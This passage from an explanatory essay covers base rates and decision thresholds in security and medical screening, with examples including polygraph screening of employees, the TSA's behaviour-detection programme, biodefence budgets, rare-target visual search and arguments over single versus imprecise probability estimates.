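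Medical decisions depend on the same kind of comparison. Ben-Haim and Dacso discuss a stool test for bowel cancer that flags 66.7% of people who have it and clears 62.3% of those who don't. If 10% of the people tested have cancer, a positive result means a 16% chance of it, and the doctor may decide to wait and watch. If 20% have it, the chance is 31%, and a colonoscopy may be the better choice. Doubling the base rate can therefore change the decision if the doctor's threshold lies between 16% and 31%.

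Analysts have found break-even points in security too. In *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006) studied devices that detect and deflect missiles fired at airliners. According to their university's engineering school, USC Viterbi, the study favoured the devices if the chance of an attack over ten years was above 40%, the losses would exceed $75 billion and the devices cost less than $15 billion. In *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, Merrick and McLay (2010) found that the answer depended on the probabilities they put in and on what the people affected cared about.

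### When the uncertainty does no harm

If the whole range of base rates lies on one side of the break-even value, the agency can act without narrowing the range, as in Hellman's argument about nuclear war. An applicant who passes the yes/no test has a Λ of about 0.1, so investigating that person would be worthwhile only if π were above about one in 10,000, which is ten times the top of the range. Everyone who believes that π is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ should therefore let the person in, even if they disagree about its value.

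Changing the stakes has a similar effect. The agency should ignore a flag at every π in the range if a malicious applicant could do less than about $1.1 million of damage, and follow up every flag if the damage could exceed about $11 billion. The estimate of π matters only between these two figures, but many of the attacks that governments worry about fall there. With B at $100 million, evidence with a Λ above 10,000 would also justify following up a flag at every π in the range.

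Matthews reports a rule of thumb from the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng that doesn't require an exact base rate. If a condition's base rate is lower than both the test's false alarm rate and its miss rate, a positive result is more likely wrong than right. In breast screening, about 0.5% of the women have cancer, while the test misses 15% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Even if the true base rate were 0.1% or 2%, a positive result would probably still be a false alarm.

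Meng's rule shows only whether p is above 50%, which is the right threshold if a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad. The agency's threshold is one in 100,000, so a flag that is almost certainly false may still be worth $1,000 to check.

Narrowing the range for π helps the agency decide only if the whole remaining range lies on one side of the break-even value. A study showing that π is at least 10⁻⁸ would remove a quarter of the range, counted in powers of ten, but would leave the decision unresolved. If the study instead showed that π is at most 10⁻⁷, the agency could stop following up single flags. An agency that can afford only one study should therefore consider which end of the range the study is more likely to move past the break-even value.

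### From one applicant to a national budget

The same calculation applies when a government decides how much to spend. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts for a very large human-caused outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year. If such an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths would range from 5 to 1,000 a year.

Comparing the deaths with a budget requires a dollar value for each death. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that rate the risk costs about $42 million a year on the low estimate and $8.3 billion on the high one, so a programme that halved the risk would be worth about $21 million or $4.2 billion a year.

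American spending on biodefence falls between the low and high estimates. *Biosurveillance*, a review of systems for detecting outbreaks, cites a government figure of almost $32 billion allocated from the 2001 attacks to 2007, or about $5 billion a year. On the low estimate, removing all the risk would be worth less than 1% of that annual spending. On the high estimate, the spending would be worthwhile if it removed at least 60% of the risk.

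The outbreak might well kill more than 100,000 people, and the average toll in Righetti's model is about 1.4 million. That toll would make both expected losses 14 times larger, at $580 million and $117 billion, so spending $5 billion a year would look excessive on the lower estimate and modest on the higher one. Changing the death toll scales both estimates equally, so they remain 200 times apart.

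The review also discusses BioWatch, a network of sensors that sample the air in American cities for dangerous pathogens. It cost about $13.7 million a year in 2005, and according to the review, most people agree that this is justified if the probability of an attack remains high. If BioWatch would prevent a tenth of the deaths in an outbreak that would otherwise kill 100,000 people, it would pay for itself at an annual risk above 0.016%, or about one in 6,000, which few people would call high. More than a quarter of the forecasters thought the risk was even lower than that.

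New evidence may not settle such a dispute. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would respond to a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer AI models. If 50% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, instead of 5%, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 1.3% instead of 0.3%. That is about a fourfold difference, much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

Some uncertainty about the rate of biological attacks does not change the decision. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 24 crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes or threats, and all 66 together killed six people, five in the anthrax letter attacks. Estimates of how often such incidents happen run from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Even at the top of that range, if incidents stayed as deadly as they have been,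 one person would die every three years, and preventing those deaths would be worth less than $3 million a year. Preventing deaths from small attacks would not justify the cost of BioWatch at either end of the range, so its supporters have to rely on the chance of a large attack.

### Choosing π to fit the decision

Suppose an applicant scores 3.2, which has a Λ of 164. The break-even base rate for investigating this person is 6.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 16 million. An official who wants to investigate can set the base rate π at 10⁻⁷, while one who wants to clear the applicant can set it at 10⁻⁸. Both values are well inside the agency's range, and neither official has to change the score or the costs.

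Someone who wants a particular decision could also find a respectable method that supports it. After 50 years without an attack, two defensible priors gave estimates 98 times apart, and counting anthrax attacks by year instead of by laboratory worker changed the rate by a factor of 500. An analyst who tries several methods and reports only the one with the convenient answer has not falsified anything, and a reader of the report could not tell that the others were left out.

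Disagreements about values can look like disagreements about facts, because the cutoff depends on the base rate π and the cost of an attack B only through their product. An official who believes that π is 10⁻⁷ and an attack would cost $100 million will choose the same cutoff as one who believes that π is 10⁻⁵ and an attack would cost $1 million. Someone who thinks the agency is too intrusive, but doesn't want to argue that the victims matter less, can argue instead that attacks are rarer.

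*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) has a breast screening example that shows how much the choice of π can change. Raising the threshold for action from a 2% chance of cancer to 5% might reduce the cancers found from 95 in 100 to 80, and the healthy women alarmed from 50 in 100 to 20. A clinic that kept its official threshold at 5% but overstated the prior odds of cancer by a factor of 2.6 would get the results of the 2% threshold.

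Analysts commonly set a cutoff by maximising Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, and some don't realise that this assumes a base rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that the method amounts to assuming that the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm equals the ratio of healthy people to sick ones. In the worked example, the method gives a cutoff of 1.5 whatever π and the costs are. If π were 10⁻⁹, that cutoff would be right only if an attack cost $1 trillion.

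In their introductory example, which uses invented data, Scurich and colleagues themselves leave out the base rate and the costs. They call a risk score of 7 the optimal cutoff because it has the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of innocent cases that the test clears). A few pages later they give the full formula, which includes both.

An openly hypothetical number can have the same effect once people quote the result. *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack* (1997) treats preparedness as insurance, so the most a government should pay is the reduction in the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it could avoid. The paper starts from an attack probability of one in 100 a year, which it describes as an illustration and not an official estimate, and considers reducing that to one in 1,000, one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

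Those three reductions are 0.009, 0.0099 and 0.00999, so the best programme is worth only 11% more than the worst. The starting probability matters far more. If the avoidable loss were $10 billion, the programmes would be worth between $90 million and $100 million a year. If the analysis had started from a probability of one in 10,000, no programme could have been worth more than $1 million a year.

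An agency can make this steering harder by fixing the base rate π before anyone sees a score and applying it to everybody. The official who chose 10⁻⁷ to catch one applicant would then have to investigate everyone who scored above 3.04, including about 1,200 innocent people in every million. Publishing the break-even value next to the estimate would also help, because readers could see how small a change in π would reverse the decision.

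An assumed value of π can be checked against screening results. If π is 10⁻⁵, a million applicants will include about ten malicious ones, and a cutoff of 1.5 should catch nine of them. The chance of catching none would be about one in 11,000, so a million screenings without a catch would make 10⁻⁵ hard to believe, provided that investigators can recognise a malicious applicant when they examine one.

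## What screening programmes reveal about the base rate

Agencies have screened employees and travellers for decades, but nobody can work out π from their records alone, because the records are a poor guide to how many malicious people a programme misses. They do give a good idea of how many innocent people it flags.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Several US agencies use the polygraph to look for spies among their own staff. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. In its 2003 study, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Council thought the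 polygraph was very unlikely to be that accurate in the field.

It worked out the results for two score cutoffs:

| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees flagged per spy caught | 200 | 20 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

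The Council calls the number of innocent people flagged per malicious person caught the false positive index. In the symbols used so far, it is

false positive index = (1 − π)/(π × Λ)

which is the posterior odds of malice after a flag, turned upside down.

The false positive index, the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it flags, depends on the test's accuracy, the cutoff and the base rate. The National Research Council found that the base rate matters most by far. If half of the people tested are guilty, as might be true of suspects in a criminal investigation, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a cutoff that catches half of the liars has a false positive index of 0.23, and 81% of those who fail are lying. If one in 1,000 is guilty, the same test has an index of about 230, and 0.4% of those who fail are lying. On the same model, raising the accuracy index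 from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the false positive index only to about a third. In the table, moving the cutoff changes it tenfold.

The base rate matters most because it can be hundreds of times higher in one use of the polygraph than in another, whereas lie detectors differ much less in accuracy.

Even an estimate of one spy per 1,000 employees is probably too high. The Council mentions one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the low cutoff would flag 20,000 loyal employees for each spy it caught. The Council accepted that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in screening, and printed curves that let readers work out this ratio for whatever rate they believed.

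### Why an agency might prefer to miss spies

The Council calls a cutoff that catches most spies "suspicious" and one that catches few of them "friendly". Several agencies seem to have chosen friendly cutoffs. The Department of Defense reported that only 290 of the 8,784 people it examined, or 3%, had reacted significantly or volunteered important information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, who had spied inside the FBI for 15 years, the bureau tested some 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. The Council judged that three such tests over those 15 years would most likely have missed Hanssen.

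With a suspicious cutoff, many people fail the polygraph, and investigators have to look into each of them because there is no more accurate follow-up test, as there is for many medical screening tests. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved cases, and the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some of them for years. Others may leave, or never apply, for fear of the same treatment. A friendly cutoff avoids most of these problems and may still deter spies or prompt people to confess, as long as they don't know how few ever fail. The Council thought such benefits likely, though it was struck by how little evidence there was about deterrence.

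The choice of cutoff also implies something about π and the stakes. Moving from the friendly cutoff to the suspicious one catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. An agency that keeps the friendly cutoff is acting as if catching one more spy isn't worth investigating 260 loyal people, or as if spies are rarer than one in 1,000. It may also have given up on catching spies with the test and be using it to deter them.

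That last policy is defensible, but the agency should not treat a pass as evidence of loyalty. Under the friendly cutoff, passing lowers the chance that somebody is a spy from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. The Council nonetheless found that many security officials believed passing "cleared" a person. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it to screen employees.

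### Two billion airline boardings

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to find terrorists by watching how passengers behaved. Its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), sent pairs of officers to scan checkpoint queues, spending about 30 seconds on each passenger. They added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points were searched and questioned further, and the officers called the police if the score rose again.

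The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed SPOT's records from May 2004 to August 2008:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Boardings at airports with SPOT | about 2 billion |
| Passengers searched and questioned | 151,943 |
| Passengers referred to the police | 14,104 |
| Arrests | 1,083 |

Of the arrests the police made, 39% were for being in the country illegally, 19% for outstanding warrants and 15% for fraudulent documents. TSA officials could not link any of the arrests directly to terrorism, and did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

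However, GAO traced the journeys of people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots that investigators had uncovered by other means, and found that at least 16 of them had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. If all 23 fell within the period of the 2 billion boardings, the base rate of such travellers was at least one in 87 million. The base rate of people planning to attack the aircraft was lower still, because one of these travellers was going to Somalia to join a terrorist group.

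We can learn very little from those 23 journeys about how well the officers spotted terrorists. The officers searched and questioned only about one passenger in 13,000. Even if they were a hundred times more likely to pick out a terrorist than another passenger, they had about a 16% chance of doing so on at least one of the 23 journeys. Nobody could check whether they had, because the SPOT database recorded no names. GAO suggested studying the airports' video recordings of these travellers to see whether they had behaved unusually.

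By 2013, TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT, but other evidence for the programme was weak. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) cited four reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT officers with 71,589 chosen at random. A larger share of the officers' group had forged documents, illegal items or grounds for arrest. GAO thought the result inconclusive because the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and airports collected the data at different times of year.

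Even better data would not have shown whether screening detects terrorists, because the study measured success by arrests and contraband. JASON had pointed out in 2008 that finding drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants is not the same as finding terrorists. Researchers use smugglers because there are enough of them to study, but the results don't show whether a calm, well-prepared attacker would show signs of stress in the queue.

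The department rejected GAO's advice to limit the programme's funding until there was better evidence, but TSA still cut the funding and shortened its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) then checked the 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. Three provided valid evidence, which covered eight of the 36 signs. Most of the others were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and the like. In a later review, GAO noted that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs worked, but none on how well behaviour detection worked.

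### Searching a whole population

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, applied the same reasoning to whole countries in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021). He estimates that the West produces about three new jihadist terrorists a year per 100 million people, or about ten a year in a country of 330 million. A test that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 3.3 million people, of whom about one in 340,000 would be a terrorist. He argues that no list of warning signs is accurate enough to overcome a base rate this low.

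The police would reply that they start with a tip-off or a suspect's contacts rather than screening whole populations. If they could narrow the search to a group where terrorists were a thousand times more common, the same test would flag about 340 innocent people per terrorist, a long list but one that a police force could work through. The argument is therefore strong against general screening but much weaker against following up specific information. Sageman's three per 100 million includes only terrorists who came to light, so the true rate may be higher.

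Computer security has the same trouble with false alarms. Axelsson predicted in 2000 that people would stop responding to alarms if nearly all of them were false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned security analysts for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that they do face a great many alarms with no attack behind them. Many were what analysts call benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected a behaviour, such as a large transfer of files at night, but somebody had a legitimate reason for it. A more sensitive detector would not help, because the analyst needs to know who was working late.

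### Detections measure a product

If a programme screens n people, the number of malicious people it catches, k, will be about

k = n × π × sensitivity

As with the 139 known spies, the screening record determines only the product of the base rate π and the sensitivity. Nine catches among 10 million people fit a base rate of one in a million if the sensitivity is 90%, but nine in 100,000 if it is 1%, so an official who wants to estimate π needs other evidence about the sensitivity.

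Catching nobody is even harder to interpret. If a programme screens a million people and the base rate is one in a billion, it will almost certainly find no malicious people. But if the base rate is one in 100,000 and the test catches only 5% of malicious people, there is still a 61% chance of finding none. By Bayes' rule, the clean record shifts the odds between a negligible threat and a very weak test by a factor of less than two. Officials could therefore read the same record as proof that the programme is unnecessary or that it needs a bigger budget.

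The obvious way to measure a test's sensitivity is to check how many malicious people passed it, but agencies seldom do. They investigate the people who fail, so every spy they find through screening has failed the test, and the sensitivity calculated from those records is 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it affects any test whose negative results nobody checks. The National Research Council found that agencies using the polygraph for screening did not collect data in a form that could show its accuracy. It added that in screening it is hard, even in principle, to establish whether someone who denies everything is telling the truth.

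A second, independent way of finding spies would help to estimate how many there are. Suppose that screening catches nine spies, that defectors and tip-offs expose ten, and that three are on both lists. Screening caught three of the ten exposed by other means, which suggests a sensitivity of 30% and a total of 30 spies. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in the next catch. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but a careful spy is likely to avoid both, so the true total is probably higher than 30. GAO's 16 alleged plotters could have served as the second list for SPOT if SPOT's database had recorded names.

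A missed case sometimes comes to light because the attack happens. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company had not told the police because, as Global News reported, it had seen no "credible or imminent planning". O’Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible several months earlier, since a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence, and that it would report the same account under the new rules. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes lawsuits alleging that the company overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that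 OpenAI gave no baseline for judging that number. Judging the old or the new threshold would also require knowing how many users with similar conversations never hurt anyone, and that number is not public. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that the shooting called for more openness about such decisions instead of more reports to the police.

### Searchers who seldom find anything

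The formula for k assumes that sensitivity is fixed, but when the test is a person looking at images, sensitivity also depends on π. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, roughly as an airport screener looks for weapons in an X-ray of a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

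Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that volunteers missed rare targets because they had fallen into a rhythm of pressing "no" too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they let volunteers take back their last answer, and the volunteers no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed rare targets more often, even when they could correct themselves, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

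Professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, so that half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

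All these experiments used base rates far higher than those for terrorists. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) got somewhat closer in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using data from a mobile phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players missed most of the items that appeared in fewer than about 0.15% of bags. That rate is still more than a hundred times the top of the range in the worked example.

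Part of the explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Under the formula for the best cutoff, the required evidence also increases as π falls. But screeners adjust to how often they find something, without regard to how much damage a missed bomb would do, so they may well end up with a cutoff that is too strict for bombs, even if it would suit a search for umbrellas.

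A sensitivity measured in a trial where half the cases are malicious is therefore likely to be too high for an airport, and an official who divides the number of catches by it will underestimate π. The effect also exaggerates trends. On the 2005 figures, a rise in the base rate from 1% to 10% would increase the number of catches twelvefold, because searchers would also find a larger share of the targets.

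### What an audit would cost

An agency could avoid the sensitivity problem by thoroughly investigating people picked at random, whatever their score. If it found no cases in about 30 million such investigations, it could use the rule of three to rule out a base rate above 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence.

The checks also have to be free of error. If investigators recognise only half of the malicious people they examine, they need 60 million checks. If they wrongly flag one innocent person in a million, they will report about 30 spies among 30 million loyal people. The study of SPOT took 11 months to screen 71,589 randomly chosen passengers. At that pace, screening 30 million people would take more than 380 years.

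Whether an audit is worth paying for depends on what the agency would do with the result. The value of information is the expected loss from the best action the agency can choose now, minus the expected loss if it could see the result before choosing. This value is zero if no possible result would change the decision.

In the worked example, following up every flag from the yes/no test costs about $10 per applicant and is worthwhile if the base rate π is above roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The table assumes that a thorough check costs $1,000, the same as an ordinary investigation.

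| Base rate to rule out | Checks without a case | Cost of the checks | Effect of ignoring flags if this is the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | $300 million | loses $890 per applicant |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | $3 billion | loses $80 per applicant |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | $30 billion | saves $1 per applicant |

As the rate gets closer to break-even, an audit costs more and a mistake matters less. Few agencies should pay $30 billion to find out whether π is slightly above or below 10⁻⁷, since either choice would cost them at most about a dollar per applicant.

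An audit against 10⁻⁵ is more promising. Suppose, for simplicity, that officials think π is either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ and give the higher rate a probability of 1%. Without an audit they should ignore flags, because following them up would gain an expected $8.90 per applicant (1% of $890) and lose an expected $9.81 (99% of $9.91). If the higher rate is true, 300,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a case, and officials would then start following up flags. The audit is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.95 × $890, or about $8.50 per applicant. If it costs $300 million, it is worthwhile only if officials use the result for at least about 35 million applicants, which is plausible for a national border but not for one sensitive site.

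The audit is worth much less to officials who are nearly sure either way. If they gave the higher rate a one-in-a-million chance, even a perfect answer would be worth only about a tenth of a cent per applicant. If they gave it a 50% chance, they would already be following up flags, so the answer could only save them from needless follow-ups, which is worth about $5.

The officials could also learn from the flags by investigating everyone flagged among the next 333,000 applicants. That would be about 3,300 people, at a cost of $3.3 million. If the base rate is 10⁻⁵ and the sensitivity is 90%, they would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious applicant. The trial would be about 90 times cheaper than the random audit because a flagged applicant is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one.

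This saving depends on the test's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is really 1%, the test flags malicious applicants no more often than innocent ones, and even at the higher base rate the trial would have a 97% chance of finding no malicious applicants. The officials should therefore measure the sensitivity first, which they can do without knowing π. They can send in people posing as attackers and count how many the test flags, as Evans and colleagues did when they inserted known cancers into a hospital's work. A few hundred would be enough to distinguish 90% from 1%. But these people will behave as the agency expects attackers to behave, and real attackers may do something it hasn't anticipated.

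## Whether a single best estimate is enough

Audits and trials take money and years, and a decision maker could ask why anyone needs them. Someone unsure about π can list its possible values, weight each by how likely it seems, and take the average. If a decision depends only on that average, it doesn't matter whether the values differ by a factor of two or ten thousand.

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, makes it plausible that a single best estimate is enough. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is 30, and the chance of drawing a black ball is 30 in 90, the same as if the urn were known to hold exactly 30 black balls.

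### One decision needs only the average

Suppose an agency investigates everyone whom a test flags. Let s be the test's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. Compared with ignoring the test, the expected gain per applicant is

G(π) = π × s × B − (1 − π) × f × C

If E[π] is the average of π over the agency's uncertainty, the average gain is

E[G(π)] = E[π] × s × B − (1 − E[π]) × f × C = G(E[π])

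This works because G is a straight line in π, so its average value is its value at the average π. Two agencies with the same E[π] should therefore do the same thing, however unsure they are. The proof requires s and f to stay fixed as π changes. If searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, as in the experiments on visual search, the agency has to average the product π × s rather than π alone.

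Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, proves the same result for any finite set of actions and outcomes. He also explains why nobody can sensibly use a number other than the average. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, but still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 60%. They would value a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents when thinking about the coin and 60 cents when thinking about the toss. A bettor could keep buying tickets from them for 50 cents and selling them back for 60.

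Kyburg's other example is a bet on the tenth toss of a die that may be loaded. The payoff depends on that toss, and the die's long-run frequencies are only a guide to it. Similarly, the agency's gain depends on whether this applicant is malicious, and π is only a guide to that.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches the same conclusion using nuclear power plant failures as an example. He adds that the right number is the mean of the possible values, though people sometimes suggest the median. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, apply decision theory to the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They grant that the theory cannot guarantee a correct choice, but argue that it helps officials combine their information and assumptions consistently.

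### The mean depends on the top of the range

The agency in the worked example knows only that π is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. One way to express this is a log-uniform distribution, which gives each power of ten the same probability, in this case a quarter. The median is 10⁻⁷, and the mean is

E[π] = (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁹)/ln(10⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

or about 11 times the median. The choice between them can reverse a decision. Following up flags from the yes/no test breaks even at a π of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so an official who used the median would just barely ignore the flags. An official who used the mean would follow them up and expect to gain about $88 per applicant.

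With the scores, the mean base rate gives a cutoff of 2.24, which catches 78% of malicious applicants and flags 12,500 innocent ones per million. The median gives a cutoff of 3.04, which catches 49% and flags 1,200. Averaged over the whole distribution of base rates, the cutoff from the mean costs about $37 per applicant and the cutoff from the median about $57.

The next table changes the ends of the range.

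| Range of base rates | Median | Mean | Cutoff x | Malicious applicants caught | Innocent applicants flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.24 | 78% | 12,500 |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.43 | 72% | 7,600 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.55 | 93% | 60,900 |

Lowering the bottom of the range by a factor of 1,000 cuts the mean by less than half, but raising the top by a factor of 10 multiplies the mean by eight, and the agency then flags almost five times as many innocent people. In the original range, the top tenfold interval contains a quarter of the probability but accounts for 90% of the mean. Keeping that range but allowing a 1% chance that π is 10⁻⁴ would nearly double the mean.

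A Bayesian can reply that the mean should behave this way, because high values of π account for most of the expected malicious applicants. But then the decision depends on how much probability the agency gives to the highest rates, for which it has the least evidence.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) takes the point further, arguing that an official who is unsure of π has little reason to be certain how much weight each value of π deserves. The official could put probabilities on the weights, and then on those probabilities, but eventually has to stop with either a definite number or an unresolved range. A small error in the weights can change a decision just as a small error in π can, and averaging provides no way to choose the weights.

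### When the spread still matters

Errors in judging individual applicants partly cancel out, but an error in π is repeated for every applicant. If the agency uses the cutoff of 2.24 for a million applicants, it loses an avoidable $103 million if π is really 10⁻⁵ and $12 million if π is really 10⁻⁹. An agency that cares only about the expected total, and learns nothing along the way, should still use 2.24, because the expected loss for each applicant is linear in π, and so is the total.

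The spread does change the chances of very good and very bad outcomes. Howard shows that the probability of several events in a group depends on the averages of π², π³ and so on, as well as the average of π. An agency certain that π was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ would put the chance of no malicious applicants in a million at 34% and the chance of five or more at 0.5%. With the log-uniform distribution, the chance of none is 69% and the chance of five or more is about 9%.

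These differences matter to a risk-averse government. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of attackers missed, because a country can recover more easily from one attack than from several at once. At the cutoff of 2.24, the expected harm is then about 70% higher with the log-uniform distribution than if π were known exactly, and the government should choose a lower cutoff.

Some people dislike disagreement between forecasts as well as risk. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives the example of an investor with two equally weighted forecasts. The optimistic one puts the chance of a boom at 50% and of a crash at 20%, and the pessimistic one reverses these. The investor values each investment under each forecast, then combines the two values, being cautious at both stages. If the investor is equally cautious at both, the result is the same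 as using only the average forecast, which gives a boom and a crash a 35% chance each. So caution about disagreement is not enough to make it affect the result. It does have an effect if the investor dislikes disagreement more than ordinary risk, as the people who avoided Ellsberg's unknown balls seemed to.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed another explanation of Ellsberg's results. People may avoid unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, a suspicion that security officials have good reason to share.

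The spread also matters if the agency can learn from the cases it confirms. An official who is certain of π learns nothing about the next applicant from catching a malicious one. With the log-uniform distribution, one confirmed case raises the estimate for the next applicant from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and lowers the best cutoff from 2.24 to 1.73. Howard found the same effect for nuclear plants, where one failure can significantly raise the probability that another plant in the group will fail.

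Learning the exact value of π would save the agency about $13 of its expected $37 cost per applicant, but it would be worth nothing to an official already certain of that value. Howard also proves that knowing whether the event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its probability. Here, knowing which applicants were malicious would save nearly all of the $37.

Finally, the averaging argument assumes one person with one set of weights, which a group may not have. Suppose one official thinks attackers are a hundred times rarer than another official does, but that an attack would do a hundred times more harm. Both therefore choose the same cutoff, 3.04. If they compromise by averaging their probabilities and their estimates of harm, the cutoff falls to 1.96, and they will investigate an applicant who scores 2.5, whom neither would investigate alone.

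A better compromise would not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a 1989 proof by Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish about groups whose members differ in both probabilities and values. Any compromise that pairs one probability assignment with one set of values, other than a member's own pair, will go against some preference that all the members share. Two agencies under deep uncertainty have this problem, and neither can avoid it by averaging its own estimates more carefully.

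### The case for keeping a range

Other writers object to using a single distribution at all. The statistician Peter Walley argued in a 1991 book that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it should be indeterminate. The philosopher James Joyce developed a similar view in papers published in 2005 and 2010.

The argument begins with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other, which may be biased either way. A person who must give a single probability of heads for each coin will probably say 50% for both, which doesn't show that only the first estimate is based on tosses.

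A precise Bayesian replies that the two coins differ in how much new evidence moves their estimates. One more head will hardly move the estimate for the well-tested coin, but will move the estimate for the untested one a good deal. Joyce answers that precise probabilities "commit a believer to extremely definite beliefs about repeated events" (quoted in Carr 2019, *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*). The log-uniform distribution, for example, gives a 69% chance that a million applicants include nobody malicious, and raises the estimate 4.6-fold after a first case. Nothing the agency knows supports a 4.6-fold rise over a twofold or a twentyfold one.

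Finding a distribution that represents ignorance is also hard. The philosopher Jake Chandler points out that people who know nothing about a quantity also know nothing about its reciprocal. Suppose one official spreads belief evenly over π, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and another spreads it evenly over the number of applicants per malicious one, from 100,000 to a billion. Both mean to assume nothing, but the first gets a mean π of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second gets 9.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 540 times lower. The log-uniform distribution gives the same answer either way, but its mean depends on where the range ends.

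Walley and Joyce conclude that a person should keep every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out. Philosophers call this set an imprecise credence and often picture it as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The person believes only what all the members agree on.

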